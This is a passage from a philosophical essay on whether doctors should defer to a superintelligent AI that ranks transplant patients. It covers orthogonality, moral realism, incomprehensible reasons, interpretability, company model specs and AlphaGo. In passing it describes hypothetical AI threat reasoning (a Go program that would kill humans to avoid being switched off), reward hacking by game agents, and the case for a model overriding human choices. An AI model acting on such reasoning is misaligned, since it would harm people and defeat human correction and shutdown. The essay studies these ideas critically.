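The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that could rewrite itself and had an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and Bostrom does not claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal its builders choose. Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version about machines that people could build. It argues that if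 humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could produce.

None of this shows that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from the possibility that an intelligent system has bad goals to stronger claims, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Because of that possibility, the hospital cannot infer that its system aims at the right thing from the fact that it is very intelligent, but the possibility is not evidence that the system aims at the wrong thing.

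Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomes the support of Hume's view but does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them.

Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, since he could plan superbly around his odd preference. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

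This defence weakens the case for deferring to a superintelligence on moral questions. In 2003 Bostrom expected a superintelligence to answer such questions more accurately than people do, but skill at planning alone would not enable it to do so.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept the first premise for general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater, and the second for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. They argue that the conclusion does not follow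 because no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

Müller and Cannon then try using the same notion of intelligence in both premises. If that notion is general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superior intellect could not do the same.

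If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it could play better with more computing power, or with no opponents left alive. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must also decide which battles are worth fighting. They ask why a machine that can look so far beyond chess could not also question whether winning at chess matters.

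Their example is an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the view they criticise, the program can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. They find this distinction arbitrary. It looks even stranger now that any leading language model can write out the supposedly inaccessible thoughts, although writing that stabbing hurts people is different from being moved by that fact.

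### Knowing what is right and doing it

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, bases a reply on this difference. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about morality. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it may be able to reconsider that goal but have no motive to change it, since changing it would normally mean fewer paperclips.

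Müller and Cannon could point out that humans revise their goals. One of Dung's two answers is that the most basic human goals may be drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. I find that comparison a little shaky because hunger strikers starve for a cause, though perhaps they override the drive without losing it.

Dung also answers that training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and training adjusts the system to score well. This works even with simple reward functions. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that collected rewards. Dung leaves open whether any reward function could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and whether the point applies to systems trained in other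 ways.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, suspects that moral learning and other learning depend on each other, partly because of the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers could not easily remove a system's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its general problem-solving. Dung again replies that ability is not motivation. This may not fully answer Railton, who writes of being *responsive* to what matters ethically, which seems to mean more than knowing about it. But Railton's hypothesis describes a tendency, so a hospital would still have to check its own system.

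Dung then takes up an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström that a superintelligence would have to be moral:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

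The premises have respectable support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent did so for internalism. At most about 41 per cent therefore accepted or leaned towards both, and Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists.

Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow any of it. Strong internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor's "I ought to" is not a sincere moral judgement. They would say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

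Even if an AI system could identify more accurately than any person which patient ought to receive a donor liver, it would rank that patient first only if its moral knowledge shaped the ranking. A system trained to maximise years of survival will rank patients by expected survival, whatever else it could tell the doctors about fairness.

Moral reflection might also fail to produce any verdict. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that a superintelligence might realistically adopt conflicting goals and be unable to act. A system that gave equal weight to A's need and B's prospects might be unable to rank the two.

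### If morality binds every rational being

Whether a system's morality could be better than ours depends on what moral standards are based on. Immanuel Kant held that they come from reason itself, so they bind every being that can reason, human or not. Other moral realists base them on something else, but agree that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks.

If either view is right, the question of the liver may have a correct answer that the doctors have missed. A better reasoner might find it, much as a better mathematician might find an error in a proof. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, hope powerful machines will be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", because people do terrible things to one another and to animals, and a powerful machine that behaved no better would do even more harm.

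Price and Vold see two difficulties with using machines as moral guides. The "getting started" problem is that people would have to tell the machines what to look for, even though people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The "destination" problem is that people who hand themselves over to moral guides may lose some of their autonomy. In Price and Vold's example, which is close to the organ case, an AI system might allocate health resources more fairly and efficiently than humans can, but someone would have to specify its goals correctly, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

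Price and Vold mainly criticise humans for ignoring the suffering of strangers. Most people can recognise that as a fault when someone points it out. A machine that corrected us in this way would appeal to standards we already partly accept, and we could often see that it was right.

The same standards would also apply to the machine. Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. If the system put B first because an easy case would improve the hospital's published survival rate, it would be using A's place in the queue to serve the hospital's reputation. Its superior intelligence would not excuse that, because this morality binds every rational being. The doctors may know less about this morality than the system does, but they know enough to recognise some violations.

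The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has remarked that how comfortable we should be with moral reasoning that goes beyond our own depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral truths, a superior reasoner's strange conclusion might be a discovery, but otherwise it might simply express values we do not share.

Realism may not be reassuring, though. In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Tim Mulgan considers what would happen if the values of rational beings converged. He argues that a machine can be reliably friendly to people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, pains and relationships. It would then have to be a rational agent, so any truth that changes what rational agents want could change what it wants. Knowledge is useful to every rational agent, and in trying to understand the universe, superintelligences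 might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside, which could leave people worse off than if they had never tried to make the machines friendly.

Mulgan's worry is very speculative, and it fits poorly with Kant's own theory, in which humans matter because they are rational beings. A machine that converged on Kant's morality would have to respect both A and B. The worry has more force against realism in general, because moral truths could exist without favouring us.

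### If standards depend on who is reasoning

Other philosophers deny that one set of standards binds every possible mind. Sharon Street defends a kind of constructivism on which an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own values. Roughly, you have a reason to do something if your judgement that you have that reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of your other values. Street even argues that a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays is making no mistake if his values really are coherent.

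Part of Street's case comes from evolution. Darwin suggested that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, and Street argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched moral truths that hold independently of us. An AI system has a different history from ours. On Street's view, a machine whose values all centred on paperclips could have every reason to make paperclips and no reason to spare us.

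Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse base ethics on how a species lives. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, but a tiger that hunts alone is not. Humans depend on trust and cooperation, so a person who breaks promises lacks something humans need. Hursthouse asks whether a character trait helps people survive, raise the next generation, enjoy life and live well in groups. An AI system has no childhood or hunger, and its owner can copy it, so it is hard to say which virtues it would need or whether it could have any.

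Suppose the system ranks B first and is faultless by its own standards. The doctors can still refuse, because carrying out the transplant, buying the system and obeying it are all their own actions. On Street's account, their reasons for these actions depend on their values. On Foot's, the reasons depend on what human beings need. On either account, a value that only the machine holds gives the doctors no reason to act.

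If machines have different moral standards from ours, the case for deferring to them is weaker. Under moral realism, a superior reasoner might at least know more about a morality that also binds the doctors. But if its standards differ from theirs, its better understanding of its own values is no more relevant to them than a bee's understanding of what the hive needs.

The system could still help the doctors apply their own values. Perhaps they have always held that waiting time should only break ties, but now favour A largely because A has waited longer. The system might notice the inconsistency before they do. They should listen, but it would be applying their own standard.

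One may object that the doctors then prevail only because they hold the scalpel. Müller and Cannon raise a related problem, arguing that someone who defends the orthogonality thesis by holding that all goals are equally good could call human extinction bad only "in my ethics" and could not argue about it with anyone who disagreed. A constructivist can admit that there is no neutral judge between the doctors and the machine. But this does not favor the machine, and the doctors can have reasons of their own without such a judge.

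Disagreement among people is harder to deal with. A's family, B's family and the surgeon may all reason consistently from different values, and appealing to "human standards" will not settle which values to use. Foot's approach gives them more in common, since they belong to the same species, but it is not obvious what the species' needs imply about allocating a single liver.

### Judging a system by its job

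People often judge someone's work without settling any of this. A referee should apply the rules fairly, whatever they privately value. People can likewise use the requirements of the job, including the hospital's policy and the duties of the medical profession, to judge a system that ranks transplant patients. The standards of a job suit machines better than the standards of a species do, because people make machines for a purpose.

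If a policy forbids favouring richer patients, and an AI system favours them indirectly by using their postcodes, the system is doing its job badly. Doctors can judge this without knowing whether the system has values or whether Kant was right about morality. They would judge the system as they judge a ventilator, by whether it works, so they would not excuse the failure on the grounds that the system "belongs to a different form of life".

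But job descriptions leave gaps. If the policy tells staff to consider both urgency and expected benefit but gives no weights, putting either patient first may comply with it. The job itself can also be bad. A system that finds pretexts for rejecting valid insurance claims may do exactly what its owner wants, and we need standards from outside the role to criticise it. Roles therefore can't fully replace the other accounts of morality, but they let the hospital check a ranking without having to choose between those accounts every time.

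### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October revision is based on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so a model that advises a transplant team should take account of medical ethics. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

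OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models must use judgement in situations that their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. These aims can conflict when a model judges that the humans are wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a model which follows instructions only literally fails people where they most need help, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz adds that models must support correction and shutdown, and say when they disagree with people's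 decisions.

In the hospital, such a model could argue for B but would then leave the choice to the doctors. OpenAI's approach is therefore the opposite of step 5, the claim that people should not overrule what they cannot judge, and it does not depend on humans being the better judges. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to outperform people, and he interprets OpenAI's position to be that a model should warn people who are making a foolish choice and then let them make it.

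Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Another criticism is that several considerations already support the answers in many of the new examples, so these examples do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases, such as the choice between A and B.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, puts even more weight on control. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if completing it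 requires working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It asked for public comments in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Both companies are choosing standards for their models although philosophers have not agreed on whether morality binds machines. One drawback of their choice is that a model that always leaves the final decision to humans also leaves a doctor free to be unfair to a patient. Price and Vold worried that ethically superior machines would take away this freedom to behave badly. The benefit is that people can still stop a model whose goals turn out to be bad, and the orthogonality thesis gives them some reason to want that ability.

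A published standard is also only a statement of what the developer intends. Bostrom points out that people may be able to predict what a superintelligence will pursue, even if they cannot follow its thinking, if its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended. The doctors would need evidence of that success in addition to the published standard. They would also need a more specific standard, since none of OpenAI's five values specifies how much weight to give A's greater need against B's longer survival. If the hospital does not decide this, the model may apply a weighting that nobody chose.

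## Whether there could be reasons that humans cannot understand

Step 3 of the argument for deferring to the hospital's AI system requires that there be reasons people could not understand however well anyone explained them. Philosophers argued about whether anything is beyond human understanding long before AI made the question practical, but most of them were thinking of truths about the world, not moral reasons.

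### Minds with a ceiling

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the possibility in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel was arguing against the thesis that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive, if not now then after learning more. Nagel considers people who keep the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives. Some things are true even though these people could never understand them. He then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above these people's. Such beings might know things that we could never conceive. We can still refer to these things using general ideas such as "something exists" or "something is true", but we could have no more specific idea of them.

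Nagel held on to the view that the truth may be beyond our reach "in virtue of our intrinsic cognitive limitations" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012).

A reader of the website AskPhilosophers objected that nine-year-olds are very smart and may only lack the time and information to understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. A nine-year-old brain that went on learning for decades might understand them. Nagel can reply that his imagined people never get past their limit, but he would then be assuming that minds have fixed limits of this kind, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

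Edward's more serious complaint is that Nagel never answers his opponents' argument. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe that some truths are beyond us, but his opponents already know that it is natural and think their argument is strong enough to outweigh this.

Edward offers a better example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The child asks why, and the players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow any but the simplest cases. The child has every concept that the explanation uses, such as "king" and "move". So a mind can have all the concepts it needs and still be unable to understand how they fit together.

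The philosopher Colin McGinn called the general idea *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are real. McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds are similarly closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

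Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys do not understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. But being able to ask is not enough, since Edward's child asks why the player resigned and cannot follow the answer. Dennett's reply still weakens the inference from animals to people. No monkey can ask for an explanation, so there may be no gap of the same kind between humans and more capable reasoners.

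### Yampolskiy's impossibility results

Yampolskiy offers several arguments to prove his claim that some of an advanced system's decisions must be beyond us.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments comes from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so without losing information, no method can shorten every string, or shorten more than about one in 500 by ten bits or more. He treats a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as one long string. An explanation must be shorter than that string to be useful, and for some strings no shorter version exists.

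Unlike most strings of bits, however, a trained model is not random noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a model performs well on new cases to the extent that it has learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. A model that predicts survival well for new patients has therefore learned something compressible. It may still be hard to understand, because a description could shrink a thousandfold and still be far too long to read. The counting argument leaves open whether any real decision is incomprehensible.

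Yampolskiy also argues that a human could never fully understand some possible minds because they have more states than a human mind. This follows only if understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states. But a physicist can explain the pressure of the air in a room, even though the air can be in more states than anyone could list.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. If decisions are like statements and explanations are like proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. But the machine would lack the missing proof too, so this does not show that it understands something we cannot. He acknowledges that the comparison may not preserve what the decisions mean.

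He is more convincing when he claims only that, in practice, people will not follow a machine with a much larger short-term memory than theirs. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine could hold a trillion. He concedes that with infinite time people might in theory follow what such a machine does.

### Conitzer's ants

Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view.

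In the second memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, even after the fact. They could not have foreseen their mistake, whereas the designers in stories about badly designed AI, such as Bostrom's paperclip-maker, usually could have.

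The story illustrates how a greater mind could act in ways that a lesser one cannot conceive, but it depends on a gap as wide as the one between ants and people. Conitzer considers the view that AI has "not much further to go". On this view, a superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He doubts this view because humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit, and because physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. The second reason is weaker, because physicists can use quantum physics and check its predictions without an intuitive picture of it.

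The memoir also doesn't support deference. The farms are a disaster for the ants, and an ant that could count would notice more anteaters and more dead ants without knowing why.

### Could we recognise a mind we could not interpret?

Edward thinks that Nagel failed to answer Donald Davidson, who argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we could never have grounds for believing in a thinker whose concepts could not be translated into ours at all.

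Suppose strange marks appear on a screen, and someone claims that they express thoughts no human language can convey. It is hard to see what would show that they express thoughts at all. We need to know what speakers' words mean to know what they believe, but we also need some idea of what they believe to work out what their words mean. In Davidson's example, a ketch, which is a type of sailing boat, goes by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that they use "yawl" differently from you, because you assume that they can see what is in front of them. Davidson thinks that all interpretation starts by assuming that the other speaker is right about most things. If we could not begin to interpret the marks this way, we would have as much reason to think that they were not language as to think that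 they were language we could not understand.

Davidson thought this argument too quick on its own and added one about truth. Statements made with a set of concepts radically different from ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable". The logician Alfred Tarski had held that a theory of truth for a language must supply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The last part translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation, and so do not really understand what "true but untranslatable" would mean.

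An interpreter would not solve the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that it can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. Davidson says we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian's words correctly. A hospital that used one AI system to explain another would face a similar doubt about whether it had understood the explanation.

The main objection to Davidson's argument is that it concerns what we could recognise, and a thinker might exist that we could not recognise. Nagel accuses Davidson of making reality depend on what our minds can grasp. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates in moving from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative sets of concepts.

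Edward thinks that Davidson can accept more of Nagel's view than Nagel realised. Davidson claims that our language can express any truth that another language can. Yet the players can explain the whole checkmate in words the child knows, and the child still cannot follow it. Superior beings might likewise state truths in English that no human could understand.

Davidson's argument also has little force against the hospital's system, which presumably writes fluent English and agrees with the doctors about most things. He allows that we can make sense of a local failure of translation when most translation succeeds. But he adds that when others think differently from us, no evidence can force us to decide whether the difference lies in their beliefs or their concepts. The reason that the vendor describes as beyond human concepts may therefore be an ordinary false belief about B.

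### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare his view to universality in computing. Given enough time and memory, any universal computer can run any program that another can, so an old laptop could slowly do everything a supercomputer does. Similarly, Deutsch thinks that a mind that can create explanations at all can reach any explanation if it has enough speed and memory, and people can add to both with paper and computers. On this view, humans have this universality and apes do not, and there is no higher level for a machine to reach.

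Carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Someone with a pencil and a few million years could do every multiplication by which the system ranked B first and still have no idea why B came out ahead. Universality in computing guarantees only that they could do the arithmetic. Deutsch's argument requires universality in *explaining*, which nobody has proved.

Deutsch could answer that the person with the pencil should look for patterns in the sums, as scientists do with everything else. Scientists have explained many things that once seemed impossible to explain. But that record includes only the problems people have solved so far, and it would look much the same whether or not some reasons were beyond human understanding.

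### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. They define the possible barrier to this work with three sets:

- C_M contains the concepts that are understandable to the machine.
- C_H contains the concepts that are understandable to the human interpreter.
- C_A contains the *alien concepts*. These are in C_M but not in C_H, they matter to the machine's computation, and nobody can effectively translate them into human terms.

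The machine may have many concepts that people lack without any of them being alien, that is, impossible for people to understand. People can learn some of them with effort, as chess grandmasters have learned concepts from the program AlphaZero. If researchers eventually describe an unnamed pattern in blood results, for example, it becomes a human concept, which shows that it was never alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, in two versions. The strong version is that humans can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge within "some explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that humans can understand *most* of its important behaviour. Both versions assume that people have as much time as they need, good explanations, memory devices and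 other tools.

They offer no argument for either version, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class. The strong principle is hardly surprising if the class contains only minds much like ours, but very bold if it contains every machine that anyone could build. They also argue that interpretability research would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak principle were false. This gives researchers a reason to hope that the weak principle is true, but it is not evidence for it.

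The weak principle would not be enough for the doctors, because an account could satisfy it by explaining 99 out of 100 of the system's rankings and still not explain the choice between A and B.

### The cardinality argument

In September 2026, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a mathematical argument that may seem to refute optimists about human understanding. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, they ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call *xeno-representations*. Unlike alien concepts, xeno-representations need not be permanently out of reach, and the researchers hope to translate some of them eventually.

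Their argument compares two infinite quantities:

1. At any point in its computation, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. Let Z be the set of all possible states.
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that do not. Every subset of Z therefore counts as a property, whether or not it means anything.
3. A finite description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code. One can arrange all such strings in a single endless list, with the shortest first, so they are *countable*.
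4. Each description picks out at most one property. The properties that people can describe are therefore countable too.
5. If Z is infinite, its subsets are too numerous for any such list, by a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor.
6. So some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

To prove step 5, suppose that P1, P2, P3 and so on is a list of every property. Pick a different state for each property on the list, and call these states z1, z2, z3 and so on. Define a new property that z1 has if and only if it lacks P1, that z2 has if and only if it lacks P2, and so on. The new property differs from every listed property in at least one state, so the list is incomplete.

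Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. A network with N states has 2^N properties. Ten on–off switches, for example, have 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. One could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it, but most of these descriptions would be far too long to use.

Pierucci and colleagues concede that the argument covers only *possible* properties. Most of these are arbitrary groupings that no network tracks or uses. They say it is an empirical question whether a trained model uses any property that people cannot express.

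A trained model consists of code and a finite list of weights. Any property it computes therefore has a finite description, which is the part of the program that computes it. The model cannot compute a property that has no finite description. The doctors' difficulty is that they may learn nothing from a description made up of billions of numbers, and this has nothing to do with the sizes of infinite sets.

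The same argument would apply to human brains. If we describe a brain by the exact voltage of each neuron, it has infinitely many possible states, and almost all ways of dividing those states into groups have no finite description. The argument would even apply to a thermometer, because there are infinitely many exact temperatures. Yet nobody concludes that surgeons or thermometers have reasons that no one could ever express.

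### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues more usefully distinguish between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it in the network, detect it reliably, and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour consistently. They have interpreted it when they can express what it represents in human concepts.

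*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a case that falls short of both. A bank's neural network gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and the bank turns down her mortgage application. She points to a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it shows about her. The bank can show her exactly where the number came from but insists it means nothing by itself. To identify a representation there, the bank would also have to change the number and see what happened to her score.

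Suppose the hospital's engineers do this and find an internal pattern that moves B up the ranking when they strengthen it and down when they weaken it, but nobody can say what it represents. The doctors would still have learned something. The engineers could compare the pattern's strength in patients who survived and patients who died, or in patients from different clinics. If it varied with the make of the scanner, the doctors would have good reason to ignore it.

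Pierucci and colleagues warn that any pattern that looks mysterious may turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. They look for structures that are stable and affect behaviour, but every label people try for them fits weakly or keeps changing. In one of their examples, all of which are hypothetical, a feature responds to a deceptive promise, to music that seems about to end but doesn't, and to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. A person might call this "a revised expectation", but the model might be tracking something more exact.

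Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models, but it is unclear how much this shows. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers usually start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search for it, so they would tend to miss anything else. But language models learn mainly from human writing, so we would expect them to share many of our concepts. Agents that learn from one another may share fewer. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents began with human language, received rewards only for success at a task, and drifted away from ordinary usage while still understanding each other.

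Even a confirmed xeno-representation would show only what drove the output, not that it counts in favour of giving B the liver.

### Must a moral reason be one that people can grasp?

Some philosophers think that moral reasons, unlike facts about blood or electrons, must be ones that people can understand. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required principles of justice to be public, so that the people who live under them can know and accept them, and know that others do too. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. On both views, a principle must be justifiable to the people it binds.

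If they are right, and the system's only reason for preferring B is one that no human could grasp, then that reason could not support a rule that A has to live under, because nobody could offer it to A as a justification. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, not single decisions, but a national policy on donor organs comes fairly close to such an institution. Whether the hospital also has a duty to explain its decision to A is a separate question.

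One may reply that a consideration can be a reason even if nobody it affects can understand it. A newborn cannot understand why a nurse pricks its heel, but testing for a disease is a good reason to do it. Scanlon can handle this case by asking what a trustee, such as a parent, could reasonably reject on the baby's behalf. But no human could be the trustee if no human could understand the reason.

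Conitzer's fifth memoir shows the harm that might come from insisting that people understand everything done for them. In it, humans who help ants may study the world freely but may act only in ways the ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, the humans steer infected ants away from the colony. They may not develop an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond what the ants could understand, and many colonies collapse. It would be strange to say that the humans had no reason to use the drug.

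This is a strong objection to a rule that permits only actions people can understand. But Rawls and Scanlon ask for a justification that people can accept. Although the ants cannot understand the biology, if they could understand anything, they could presumably understand that the drug would keep them alive.

### An ungraspable fact and an ungraspable reason

A patient who knows no biochemistry can accept "this prevents your death" as a reason to take a drug. The patient does not understand how the drug prevents death, but does understand why preventing death is a reason to take it. Much of what people would call a machine's incomprehensible reasons may be like this. A system might predict, from a pattern in the blood results that nobody can describe, that patient B would live fifteen years longer with a donated liver than patient A would. The doctors would understand why this favours giving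 the liver to B, and they could check the prediction against the system's record and weigh it against A's greater need.

Edward's chess example suggests that the ranking might instead depend on a thousand considerations, each easy to grasp, whose combined effect nobody can take in. The doctors could not check how the considerations add up, but they could still go through the list and object to any item that should not be there, such as a patient's income.

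A *reason* that humans could not understand would be much stranger. The doctors would know every relevant fact that anyone could explain to them, but still could not see why those facts favoured B. The reason would have nothing to do with anyone living longer, suffering less or getting a fair turn, or with anything else people care about or could come to care about.

It is hard to rule out completely that there are reasons humans cannot understand. A three-year-old understands that hitting hurts, but not why a nurse must keep a patient's illness secret from the neighbours. Nagel could say that adults may likewise be unable to understand some further moral consideration.

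However, adults have learned moral concepts they once lacked. Activists in the United States began to use the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, and many women recognised at once what had been happening to them at work. The new concept drew on things they already understood, such as fear, power and humiliation. A machine might teach people moral concepts in the same way. This evidence is one-sided, though, because the historical record includes only the moral ideas that somebody managed to grasp.

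So there might be moral reasons that no human could understand. But a vendor who claims that the system preferred B for such a reason couldn't understand it either, and has no way to tell whether the preference came from that reason or from a fault in the system.

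## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

When a Go program plays a move that nobody understands, the players watching, like the hospital's vendor, can't tell whether it rests on a deep idea or a fault. But Go players can play on to see who wins, and they can study the move for years afterwards. Games are therefore a good place to check whether people can come to understand machine reasons that at first look unintelligible.

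### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, a common move called a shoulder hit, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to let the opponent take too much territory along the side.

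According to a comment in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the commentators first suspected the move was a "misclick", then admitted they did not understand it, then called it a known bad move, and finally changed their minds. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said it was not a human move. AlphaGo calculated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

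Players later explained the move in ordinary Go terms, as giving up territory at the side in return for influence over the centre. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, quotes the Korean professional Song Taegon as saying, two games later, that people had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. So the figure of 1 in 10,000 measured how unlikely a person was to play the move, not how hard it was to understand. Move 37 fits the first of two categories that Pierucci and colleagues describe: ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can grasp once they see them, and distinctions for which people have no concept.

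The match also showed that strange moves are not always insightful. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after a clear mistake at move 79. In the fifth, it played another move that looked like a mistake, but Google said it might have been a creative new idea. Experts watching live had little to help them judge whether a strange move was a mistake or a good new idea.

### What changed in human Go

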